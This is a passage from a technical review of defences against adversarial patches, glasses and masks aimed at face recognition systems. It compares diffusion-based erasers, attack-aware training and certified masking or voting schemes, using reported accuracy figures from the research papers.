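A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the whole image to mask the attack, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that this fails against patches, because a little noise leaves the patch intact and enough noise to remove it also destroys the structure of the picture. On ImageNet, a classifier protected by DiffPure got only 10.5% and 15.2% of images right under two adaptive patch attacks.

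In the same experiments, Kang and colleagues noticed that at a moderate level of noise the model restored most of the picture but struggled with the patch. They suggest that a patch is unlike anything in the natural images the model learned from. DIFFender uses this weakness to locate the patch. The software adds noise to the image and cleans it twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. The two versions differ most where the patch is. The software averages the difference over three runs, turns it into a mask marking the area, and smooths and widens the mask's edges. The same diffusion model then repaints the marked area. Repainting takes much longer than locating the patch, so the software repaints only when it has found something. The researchers tuned the prompts on eight attacked images of objects and did not retune them for faces.

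DIFFender was tested against two attacks on LFW, with the FaceNet recogniser. Realistic stickers in carefully chosen positions cut accuracy to 42.8%. DIFFender, the best defence in the comparison, raised it to 60.7%, so almost four in ten stickered faces were still misidentified. An attack that optimises both the position and the content of a patch cut accuracy to 56.3%, and DIFFender raised it to 81.1%. Clean accuracy stayed at 100%, but only because the test used images that the recogniser already identified correctly.

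Neither face attack took the defence into account. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, labels both as non-adaptive. The adaptive evidence comes from object recognition. Under an attack that combined BPDA with averaging over the model's random noise, accuracy with DIFFender was 88.3% and 71.9% for two kinds of patch, compared with 0% and 8.2% without a defence. It is unknown whether that resistance extends to faces, and PatchZero's record is a reason for caution.

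Accuracy also falls as patches get larger. For objects, Wei and colleagues report 88.3% accuracy with patches covering 5% of the image, 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. Glasses are near the lower end of that range, but a patterned face mask would cover more than 15%.

### What erasing costs people who wear ordinary glasses

Glasses cover the eyes, and a recogniser loses a lot of accuracy when that region is erased. Liu and colleagues measured this loss by giving the eraser the exact outline of the attack, to rule out mistakes by the locator. An ordinary recogniser's accuracy was 89.4% on clean images and 64.2% after the glasses were blanked out. It was 83.0% after a sticker was blanked out and 62.0% after a respirator mask was, only slightly lower than for glasses even though the mask hides much more of the face.

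The experiment gives a rough idea of what would happen to an honest person whose frames the locator mistook for an attack. With the frames erased, the ordinary recogniser would get about 25 more photographs wrong in every 100. Training with holes reduces that to fewer than 3, since accuracy falls only from 94.1% to 91.4%, but adding the grid raises it to about 9. Putting an eraser in front of an unmodified recogniser is the simplest arrangement, but it would cause the most errors for glasses wearers whose frames are mistaken for an attack.

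None of these papers reports results for glasses wearers as a group, so average accuracy could hide a locator's mistakes on ordinary glasses. If a tenth of the people in a test wore glasses and the software blanked all their frames, overall accuracy with the hole-trained recogniser would drop by less than 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues observed a drop of about 0.1 points, which suggests that their locator left most ordinary frames alone. But the size of the drop also depends on how many people in the test wore glasses, and it is little evidence of how the locator treats thick or brightly patterned frames, which look most like an attack.

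Repainting fills the hole that blanking leaves but can't recover the missing information. The generator works from the rest of the face and from what faces generally look like, so it paints plausible eyes that are not necessarily the wearer's. Repainting was clearly better than blanking on images of objects. Kang and colleagues found that one classifier got 91.4% of clean images right with repainting and 86.3% without it, with gains of four to six points under attack. But a classifier may need only a generic leg to recognise a chair, whereas a face recogniser must distinguish one person's eyes from another's. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on faces or report how often a repainted face matches a stranger. If the generator tends to paint similar eyes on everyone, false matches could rise, so a repainted photograph would be a poor choice for enrolment.

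Some older defences smooth or compress the whole photograph without first locating the accessory. In the DIFFender face test, JPEG compression cut accuracy on clean images from 100% to 44.1%, and a smoothing filter cut it to 19.9%. Kang and colleagues attribute these losses to the recogniser's reliance on small local features. Other tests found JPEG compression almost harmless to clean images, with accuracies of 88.6% in the RADAP paper and 90.0% in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. Differences in the recogniser, the task or the strength of compression might explain the gap. Compression did not stop the attacks either, and white-box impersonation still succeeded at least 93% of the time in the simulated-head tests.

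### Newer methods and the worst case

Several other erasers look for general signs of a patch. Jedi searches for areas with high entropy, meaning unusually irregular pixel values, and fills them in from their surroundings. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks. In the DIFFender face test, however, it raised accuracy against realistic stickers by only about one point, from 42.8% to 43.9%. An ordinary cartoon sticker or a pair of glasses with a smooth pattern need not be especially irregular.

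*DiffPAD* (2024) is similar to DIFFender but faster, needing two rounds of image generation per photograph instead of at least four. The paper tests it on faces with the VGG Face recogniser, but the method assumes that a square can enclose the patch, and a square around a pair of glasses would cover much of the face. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025), which proposes another defence, found visible remnants of patches after DIFFender had repainted images. Its own method can fail when a patch blends into a noisy background. Attackers are working on this kind of concealment, and *IAP* (2025) presents a method for making patches hard to see.

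The broadest recent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC, an eraser that labels pixels much as PatchZero does, was easy to bypass. DIFFender resisted attacks better than another generative-model defence because its random noise makes an adaptive attack harder to train. PAD remained largely unaffected. These tests used object detectors, so the ranking may not hold for face recognition, where the patch sits on the features used for recognition.

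*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* describes a system that moves a camera around the face and combines several views before deciding, without erasing anything from the image. In its face tests, all run in simulation, BPDA impersonation succeeded in 4% of cases and dodging in 8%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The approach needs a movable camera and a person who stays in view, so it may suit a door better than a crowded street.

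None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RADAP's neural locator makes a guarantee hard to prove, and the same is true of any eraser that relies on a network to find the patch. Certified masking schemes instead cover parts of the image in a fixed, exhaustive way, but their guarantees are limited. In the RADAP tests, one such scheme, PatchCleanser, correctly identified only 5% of faces under a glasses-shaped attack.

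## Does training on attacks teach a recogniser to resist them?

Unlike erasing, which usually alters only the photograph, attack-aware training (often called adversarial training) changes the recogniser. Developers show it attacked images labelled with the correct names, so that it learns to identify the wearer with the accessory still in view. The finished system needs no locator and runs as fast as before. However, developers have to choose the training attacks in advance, and a real attacker can use different ones.

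### Training on ordinary glasses

Sharif and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing the four networks for their 2019 attacks. They pasted glasses with generated patterns that were not designed to deceive a network onto test photographs. The VGG network trained to recognise 143 people then failed to identify the wearer 26.87% of the time, and the one trained on 10 people failed 7.81% of the time. The researchers suspected that some people in the training data never wore glasses in their photographs, so they added two copies of each training image with generated glasses pasted on. The failure rate fell to about 5% for the larger network and 3% for the smaller one, and adding more copies did not reduce it further.

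The same remedy did not help the two OpenFace networks. The team had to deepen them and add 10 copies of each image for one network and 100 for the other. Ordinary glasses still stopped the networks from recognising 14% and 22% of wearers. Sharif and colleagues think OpenFace's small size may be the cause, since it has 3.74 million adjustable weights, compared with about 268.5 million in the original VGG network.

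The extra training helped people wearing ordinary glasses, but it gave no visible protection against computed glasses, which dodged all four networks in every digital attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the wearer's own name received a probability below 1%. Liu and colleagues trained the recogniser in RADAP, their blanking defence, on faces with random holes, but this did not protect the recogniser from adversarial glasses when it ran without the eraser.

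### Training against the worst pattern

Attack-aware training replaces the ordinary glasses with the most harmful pattern that the developers can find. Its goal is usually written as a nested problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here f_θ is the recogniser and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training example is a photograph x with the correct name y. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the developers assume an attacker could produce, and x′ is one of them. The loss L measures how wrong the answer is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the recogniser assigns to the correct name. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

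The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's problem of searching for the altered image with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The training software then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image, which is the outer part and the developer's problem. It searches again for each new batch of photographs, because a pattern that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

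The maximum loss matters because harmful patterns are rare. If one pattern in 10,000 raises the loss to 4.6 and all the others leave it at 0.1, the average loss over random patterns is 0.10045, so the harmful pattern barely affects training on random glasses. Training on the maximum loss of 4.6 concentrates on that pattern.

No search can try every pattern, so the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for a harmful one in small steps. At each step it calculates which colour change to each pixel would raise the loss, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and pulls back any that have gone beyond the permitted limits. After dozens of steps it has usually found a harmful pattern, though not necessarily the worst one. Attack-aware training therefore does not guarantee that the recogniser will resist every permitted pattern, and its value has to be measured by attacking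 the finished recogniser.

### Why training on faint noise fails against glasses

The choice of A(x) largely determines what the recogniser learns. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, first tried the standard choice, in which the attacker may change every pixel by a few colour levels. They used a VGG network that recognised ten celebrities, with 3,178 training images and 470 test images. Without an attack, the undefended network identified 98.9% of the test images correctly. For the dodging attacks, they digitally pasted on the same frames as in the 2016 glasses study, and they computed the attacks with full knowledge of each defended network.

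Training with a noise limit of 8 colour levels out of 255 gave the best resistance of this kind, but accuracy was still below 40% under strong glasses attacks and fell below 70% on clean images. At a limit of 16 levels, training made no progress. Raising the limit gradually from 4 levels to 32 kept accuracy on clean images higher but left the network far less resistant to glasses.

Wu and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (1,000 in this experiment) and returns the most common answer. It is a different method from the smoothing that yields certificates against patches. Against glasses, accuracy was below 20% even for fairly weak attacks and often close to zero for strong ones.

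These failures could mean either that the networks were unable to learn to resist noise, or that they learned to but it didn't help against glasses. The researchers tested this by attacking the same networks with faint noise. When each pixel could change by 4 levels, a network trained on noise that gradually increased to 16 levels identified 84% of images correctly, while the ordinary network identified fewer than 2%. Smoothing also worked well against the kind of noise it was designed for. The networks had learned to resist faint noise, but this gave them little protection against glasses.

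### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues then replaced the noise with a rectangle that could contain any colours and sit anywhere in the image. They reasoned that glasses, stickers and similar objects all cover part of the picture, and that an attacker must keep that part small to avoid suspicion. The rectangle measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels in a 224 × 224 face image, about 10% of the area.

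For each training image, the search chooses a position first and then a pattern, because computing a full pattern for every position would take too long. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the image in steps of five pixels and keeps the position where the rectangle raises the loss most. It then uses PGD to compute the colours inside the rectangle in 30 or 50 steps. A faster version uses a single calculation to estimate which parts of the image affect the answer most, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 most promising positions.

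The training attack is designed to cause any wrong identification rather than a particular one, so the developers do not have to guess whom an impersonator might choose. Training on the attacked images took five passes through the data.

The networks trained on rectangles kept much more of their accuracy under the glasses attack than the noise-trained and smoothed ones did. Wu and colleagues show these results as curves without exact figures. The faster search gave slightly worse protection than the full one, and the shape of the rectangle made little difference as long as PGD had enough steps. Training on rectangles lowered clean accuracy only slightly. The ordinary network got 465 of the 470 clean test images right, and the four rectangle-trained versions got between 458 and 464.

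Exact figures are available for a second attack, a square patch with the same pattern on every photograph, meant to make the recogniser identify everyone as one chosen person. The software placed the patch at random positions. The table shows the percentage of faces identified correctly. Its last column gives the results for the 100 × 50 rectangle and the full search.

| Share of image under the patch | Ordinary network | Faint-noise training | Randomised smoothing | Rectangle training |
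|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| 5% | 81 | 48 | 62 | 99 |
| 10% | 41 | 34 | 36 | 98 |
| 15% | 19 | 29 | 34 | 97 |
| 20% | 10 | 24 | 25 | 81 |
| 25% | 6 | 19 | 16 | 24 |

Training on faint noise reduced accuracy against small patches. When the patch covered 5% of the image, the ordinary network was right far more often. Training on rectangles worked almost perfectly against patches up to one and a half times the size of the training rectangle, but accuracy then fell from 97% to 24% as the patch grew from 15% to 25% of the image. The other rectangle-trained versions were 25 to 44% accurate when the patch covered 25% of the image, though one still got 92% right when it covered 20%. A developer who expects patterned face masks therefore can't rely on training with a rectangle the size of a pair of glasses.

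The patch test is easier for the defender than the glasses test in one respect, because the attacker has to use one pattern for many photographs and cannot choose where it goes. The recogniser also has only ten people to tell apart, so it needs little detail from the uncovered part of the face.

### A wider test with FaceSec

In 2021, Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, tested rectangle training on more people and more networks. Two members of the team had helped to invent the method, and they describe its earlier benefit against glasses as an 80% improvement. FaceSec is a set of tests that vary the type of attack, the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and whether one pattern has to work on several photographs. It includes faint noise over the whole face and three digital versions of physical attacks:

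- glasses with freely coloured frames
- stickers on the cheeks and forehead, covering about 20% of the image
- face masks with a grid of 16 × 8 coloured cells, because cloth cannot hold a finely printed pattern.

The mask was an effective attack despite its coarse grid. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, masks dodged recognition at least 99% of the time on all five undefended networks. One grid shared by 20 photographs still succeeded in 56 to 91% of cases, while shared glasses succeeded in 62% of cases on one network and at most 23% on the others.

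Tong and colleagues retrained all five networks with the rectangle method, each as a classifier for a fixed list of 100 people, and attacked them again, testing only dodging. The retrained VGGFace network identified more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. Retraining FaceNet cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24%, but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against the other three networks, all of the ArcFace type.

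Size alone does not explain this pattern, because the stickers covered about twice as much of the image as the training rectangle and VGGFace still resisted them. Tong and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on both the type of attack and the design of the network. They do not explain why FaceNet made masks easier to resist. Each person supplied one test image, so a rate such as 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and its difference from 100% is much too large to be due to chance.

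These results weaken the case for rectangle training as a general defence. Its success on one network may not carry over to another, even against the same attack. Testing only with glasses would have made the VGGFace version look safe and the FaceNet version look poor, while testing only with masks would have reversed the ranking.

### Fixed lists and open recognition

FaceSec also compares fixed-list classifiers with systems that compare embeddings, which it calls open. To dodge a classifier, the attack raises its loss on the correct name. To dodge an open system, it increases the distance

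d = 1 − similarity(F(x′), F(x*))

where F turns an image into its embedding, x′ is the attacked image and x* is the wearer's stored photograph. An impersonator uses the victim's stored photograph instead and reduces the distance.

The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attackers who knew neither the network's design nor its training data. They computed the patterns against a group of substitute networks. None of the systems in the table had a defence.

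| Dodging attack | VGGFace, fixed list | VGGFace, open | FaceNet, fixed list | FaceNet, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 40 | 26 | 83 | 55 |
| Glasses | 23 | 79 | 13 | 54 |
| Stickers | 5 | 56 | 1 | 13 |
| Face mask | 26 | 67 | 30 | 62 |

All three accessories transferred much better to the open systems than to the fixed-list ones. The comparison is not exact, because the two kinds of system used different test photographs, and the open systems applied a threshold that let through 1 in 1,000 impostors. Transfer was also weaker when the attacker had only one substitute network. According to an appendix to *FACESEC* (2021), most glasses and sticker attacks made that way succeeded only about 20% of the time on open systems. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a modern system by tests on a fixed list, and Tong and colleagues retrained only the fixed-list versions.

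FaceSec found that knowing a recogniser's design helped attackers more than knowing its training data. Stickers succeeded against the fixed-list FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew the design, and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training photographs. Retraining a public design on secret images is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker from computing useful patterns, though FaceSec did not test this on retrained networks.

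### Training a recogniser that compares embeddings

An open recogniser has no list of names from which to calculate a loss, so its training works with pairs of photographs. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, adapt the nested problem accordingly. In simplified form, their goal is

minimise over θ: average of [ max ‖F(x′) − F(y)‖² − min ‖F(t′) − F(y)‖² ]

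Here x and y are photographs of the same person, t is a photograph of someone else, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two embeddings. x′ and t′ are x and t with a patch added. The maximum represents dodging, where the patch pushes two embeddings of one person apart, and the minimum represents impersonation, where it pulls the embeddings of two people together. The outer step adjusts the recogniser to undo both effects. A further term, omitted here, stops training from pushing different people's embeddings apart without limit.

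Arvinte and colleagues placed each patch at random and searched only for its pattern, because searching for the worst position takes a lot of computation. With real photographs, the network improved on the training images but got worse on new ones. They suspected that it was using shortcuts, such as separating two people by their poses without learning much about their faces. To prevent this, they used an image generator to produce a version of one person with the pose, hair and background of the other. Training with random positions worked on pairs like these.

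They tested the trained recogniser on 27 people who were not in its training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that two randomly chosen images of the same person get a higher similarity score than two randomly chosen images of different people. A perfect system scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and tried to impersonate someone.

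| Training method | No attack | Glasses | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, real pairs | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| Rectangle search | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Random positions, generated pairs | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

The generated pairs gave a small advantage over the rectangle search of Wu and colleagues. Part of the new method's score in the table came from two measures that need no retraining. Without them, it scored 0.773 against glasses. Comparing mirror images as well as the originals raised the score to 0.812, choosing the most representative stored photograph of each person raised it to 0.831, and doing both raised it to the 0.868 in the table. An operator could easily copy both measures, and the second is another reason to insist on a clear photograph at enrolment.

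Dodging remained a serious weakness. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new method caught 25.2% of dodging attempts and the rectangle search caught 19.8%. Arvinte and colleagues point out that a dodger can use any sufficiently wrong embedding, while an impersonator has to reach a particular one. Neither version would be adequate for a watchlist, where dodging is the main threat. The adversarial frames also covered only 2.6% of the image, compared with 6.5% in the 2016 study.

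The recogniser in this experiment was a modified VGGFace network, an older and weaker design than ArcFace. FaceSec includes ArcFace networks but retrains them only as fixed-list classifiers. The two studies do not show whether a current embedding system could learn to resist adversarial glasses and still tell thousands of people apart. Some later defences, such as PatchZero, apply attack-aware training to the locator instead of the recogniser. According to *IAP*, SAC does too.

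### What the training costs

The inner search makes training slow. In ordinary training, the software evaluates each image once, then works backwards through the network to calculate how the weights should change, which takes roughly twice as long as the evaluation. With the faster rectangle search, 50 steps of PGD and 30 trial positions, each image needs about 60 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wu and colleagues needed only 5 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the original network, which would reduce the total to about ten times the original computation. That is easily manageable for 3,178 images but a considerable amount of computation for a recogniser trained on millions.

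Arvinte and colleagues report that, on a single graphics card, the rectangle search took about 25 hours and their own method about 11. The 11 hours exclude roughly 14 hours for training the image generator, so the two methods take about the same time unless the developer already has a generator or can reuse the one they train.

A retrained recogniser also produces different embeddings, so an operator who installs one would normally have to recompute the stored embedding of every enrolled person, which requires the original photographs. Operators who buy a closed product can't retrain it themselves and depend on the vendor.

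Training on attacks reduces accuracy on clean images by widely varying amounts. Rectangle training reduced it by at most 1.5 percentage points for ten celebrities. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to traffic signs, the most resistant version's accuracy across all signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%, although it still recognised every clean stop sign. A small loss on ten well-photographed people is weak evidence about a border system, where one extra error in a hundred would send many travellers to the manual desk. The studies also do not report whether the remaining errors fall more heavily on people who wear glasses.

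### Shapes and materials that training did not include

Wu and colleagues tested the rectangle-trained face network on three shapes it had not seen: a group of triangles and a circle, a single large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face. The network resisted all three well. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) trained three recognisers, FaceNet, SphereFace and CosFace, more narrowly, on images attacked with one sticker. Attacks with the same sticker then succeeded less often, but when the attacker switched to another sticker, the success rate changed by at most 3.06 percentage points compared with no defence.

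The difference probably lies in what the inner search could vary. A network trained against a single sticker can simply memorise it, but when the search is free to choose a rectangle's colours and position, the network sees a new worst case for every image, and memorising one object is not enough. This would also explain why the networks of Sharif and colleagues learned so little from ordinary glasses. A developer who wants protection against unfamiliar accessories should therefore let the search vary as much as possible, although each additional thing it varies makes it slower.

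Some attacks don't fit the rectangle model, however long the search runs. Wei and colleagues describe one that combines a local patch with imperceptible noise over the whole face. Rectangle training offers almost no protection against the noise. When Wu and colleagues let an attacker change every pixel by up to 4 colour levels, the rectangle-trained networks identified at most 3.4% of faces correctly. A worn object can hardly produce such faint noise, but an attacker who can submit an image file to a phone app could use it.

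Wei and colleagues also describe patches that imitate the patterns of a generative model, which helps them transfer to unknown systems. Rectangle training allows the attacker to use those colours, but PGD follows whatever direction raises the loss fastest and may never produce anything similar, so the recogniser could later encounter an allowed pattern that it was not trained on.

The effect of an accessory's material has been tested least. Wu and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and Arvinte and colleagues all added the accessories to photographs by computer. Wu and colleagues argue that, for flat frames, such tests should if anything understate the protection. Their argument does not apply to a 3D-printed covering, which can change the shadows and the apparent shape of the face outside the region that the training allowed for. FaceSec's mask is the only one of these attacks designed around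 the limits of a particular material, and the one that most of the retrained networks failed to resist.

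## Can a system prove that no small accessory changes its answer?

Attack-aware training can only show that a recogniser resists the patterns somebody has tried. A certificate also covers the patterns nobody has tried. Write g for the complete system, including any defence, and A(x) for the set of all images that differ from the photograph x only inside one patch of an agreed size and shape. A certificate for x is a proof that

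g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x)

The proof covers patches of any colour, anywhere in the image, even if the attacker knows everything about the system, so an adaptive attack gains nothing as long as it stays within the proof's limits. Defences without such a proof have a poor record. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report that other researchers broke the leading practical defence against patches at the time, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet to 14%.

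A certificate guarantees that no patch of the agreed size can change the system's answer for a particular photograph, even if that answer is wrong. If the system mistakes Anna for her cousin and no patch can change that, the photograph still qualifies. Certified accuracy counts only photographs that are both certified and correctly identified. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since the system may still identify an uncertified photograph correctly under a particular attack. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than agreed, if there is a second patch, or if anything outside the patch changes.

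### Voting on narrow bands

Levine and Feizi's proof relies on counting votes. Their network classifies one vertical band of the image at a time, s pixels wide, with everything else blanked out, and votes for the class it finds there. A band starts at every column, and bands that run off the right edge continue at the left, so an image w pixels wide produces w bands. The class with the most votes wins. The network may also abstain on a band, or vote for several classes if the evidence for each is strong.

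Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch m pixels wide, starting at column i. A band touches the patch only if it starts somewhere between column i − s + 1 and column i + m − 1. There are

t = m + s − 1

such starting points. All the other bands contain exactly the same pixels as before, so their votes can't change.

In the worst case, all t affected bands had voted for the leading class and now vote for one rival instead. The leader loses t votes and the rival gains t. If the leader had n₁ votes and the rival n₂, the leader still wins when

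n₁ − t > n₂ + t, which is the same as n₁ − n₂ > 2t

A lead of more than 2t over the runner-up therefore certifies the answer. A lead of exactly 2t can end in a tie, which the system settles by a fixed order of classes. The argument does not depend on how the network works or what the patch looks like.

The example uses an image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with bands of 19 pixels. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) used this band width when it applied the method to a newer type of network. The glasses in the table are illustrative, and their frames fit inside a box 150 pixels wide and 60 high. The example results assume that every band casts one vote.

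| Patch | Direction of bands | Bands touched | Lead needed | Closest result that earns a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 32 pixels wide | vertical | 50 | more than 100 | 163 votes to 61 |
| Glasses, 150 pixels wide | vertical | 168 | more than 336 | none, with only 224 votes |
| Glasses, 60 pixels high | horizontal | 78 | more than 156 | 191 votes to 33 |

With vertical bands, the glasses leave only 56 of the 224 bands untouched. Even if the network's predictions from all 56 are correct, the attacker can outvote them with the other 168, so a better network would not help. With horizontal bands, the frames miss 146, so the untouched bands are in the majority.

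The requirement is still severe, because the system would have to identify the wearer separately from at least 191 of the 224 strips. Each strip is only 19 pixels high, and some show little more than forehead or chin. A developer who assumes that glasses always sit over the eyes can relax the condition a little. The attacker then controls 78 known strips, and the correct name must lead by more than 78 votes among the other 146, for example 113 to 33. But that certificate would not cover a patch of the same size on a hat.

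The method's early results on photographs of objects were modest. Using vertical bands, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, against patches of 5 × 5 pixels. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.8%. On ImageNet, also with vertical bands, they certified 13.9% against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, and accuracy on unaltered images was only 44.6%. On handwritten digits, they certified 53.2% with vertical bands and 45.3% with horizontal ones, though digits are a poor guide to faces.

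Newer networks have improved these figures. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three later voting systems. The best two certify about 41% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches. Their accuracy on unaltered images is about 71%, while comparable networks without a defence exceed 80%. The design lowers accuracy because each vote uses only part of the picture.

Voting has the advantage of handling patches of different sizes. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width did not seem to depend on patch size, so an operator can use one trained network and require a larger lead for a larger patch. PatchGuard, a related defence, must be set up for a specific patch size. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, it guarantees nothing against patches even slightly larger.

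### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, blanks out a small part of the image. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any allowed patch, and doesn't need to know which one. Unlike erasers that try to locate an accessory, PatchCleanser uses the same masks for every image, so an attacker can't change where they go.

Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure in a form that comes down to three steps:

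1. Classify the image without a mask, and then once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. For each mask whose answer differs from the unmasked one, add every mask in the set in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the unmasked answer.

An image is certified if the classifier gives the right answer, y, under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and let H be a mask that completely hides the patch.

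With mask H applied, the attacked image and the original are identical, so the classifier answers y. It still answers y when any second mask is added, because it did so on the original image for every pair of masks. H therefore always passes the second step.

If the attacked image gets a wrong answer under one mask, the software adds every mask, including H, to that masked image in the second step. H removes the patch, so the answer changes to y and the first mask fails. The second step therefore rejects every wrong answer.

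Two cases remain. If the unmasked answer is wrong, H gives a different answer, goes to the second step and passes, so the system returns y. If the unmasked answer is right, any mask that gives a different answer is wrong and fails the second step, so the system returns the unmasked answer, which is y.

With 36 masks, checking the condition takes 666 images: 36 with a single mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks. An ordinary answer needs only the original and the 36 single-mask images when those masked images all give the same result. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures containing several objects, describes the number of masks as a computational budget. Using fewer masks saves time, but each has to be larger to leave no gaps, and larger masks hide more of the picture.

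According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, for a square patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.8% clean accuracy for the same network without a defence, so the masking lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. It also reports 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy for Levine and Feizi's method at the same patch size.

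The number of classes greatly affects certified accuracy. PatchCleanser achieves 96.4% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Part of the gap with full ImageNet arises because the ten classes are easy to tell apart. But more classes also mean more ways to misclassify a masked image, which is a reason to expect lower certified accuracy when a recogniser has to distinguish thousands of people.

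### CertMask and the missing step

CertMask is designed to avoid the second round. It places its masks so that every possible patch lies completely under k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests, and classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree and one answer appears exactly k times, it returns that one, on the assumption that those votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer.

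The reported results are better than PatchCleanser's. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent, with both methods using a vision transformer.

| Images and patch size | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 | 84.1 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
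| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.7 | 89.1 | 98.8 | 96.4 |

However, the proof is incomplete, because none of the paper's four theorems shows that the final answer stays the same. They establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed, but the rule for combining the answers still allows an attack. Suppose that six masks hide the patch completely and give the right name, and a seventh hides most of it and also gives the right name. The right name has seven votes, so no name has exactly six, and the system returns the most common answer. If the patch controls the remaining images, that answer is wrong. The figures in the last column may therefore include photographs for which a patch could still change the answer.

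Lyu and colleagues say CertMask is faster than PatchCleanser because its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks, so it may not be faster in practice. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in the main test, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images, compared with 666 for a full PatchCleanser check with 36 masks. The paper does not report measured running times.

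### Certificates for images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates come from tests on clean photographs, but the image from a camera at a door may already include an adversarial accessory. Running the two-mask check on that image doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an attack has changed the classifier's answer on a certified image, the attacked image always fails the check. It fails because the mask that hides the patch brings back the original answer, while the check requires every masked answer to match the unmasked one. PatchCleanser may still recover the right name, but it can't show the operator that this particular answer is guaranteed.

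MRCert can prove this for some images by using up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the answer, it treats the image as harmless and returns that answer. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask such that adding any two more doesn't change the answer, and returns the answer under that mask. If there is none, it finally applies two masks first and tests whether adding two more changes the answer.

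Issuing a certificate requires one extra mask in each case. If an image seems harmless, the answer must stay the same under every combination of three masks. If it seems to contain a patch, there must be a first mask after which the answer stays the same under every combination of three more. A certificate means that the answer would have been the same without the patch, so a visitor in printed glasses would have received the same decision if the area under the frames had shown bare skin. This holds only if the image contains at most one patch of the allowed size, and it doesn't protect against a mistake the system would have made anyway.

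The stricter condition lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, MRCert has a clean accuracy of 81.3% and certifies 39.5% of images. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, has a clean accuracy of 81.4% and certifies 53.4%, but it can't certify attacked images. MRCert guarantees both the right answer and a certificate under every allowed attack for 15.6% of clean images. With 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image, that share rises to 38.7%.

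Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images from each dataset. MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet images whose answer the 16-pixel patches had changed, and PatchCURE did so for none.

Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. The paper reports 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser on the same task. A 2.4-second delay might be acceptable at an office door, but a single card would be too slow to check every face in a busy street.

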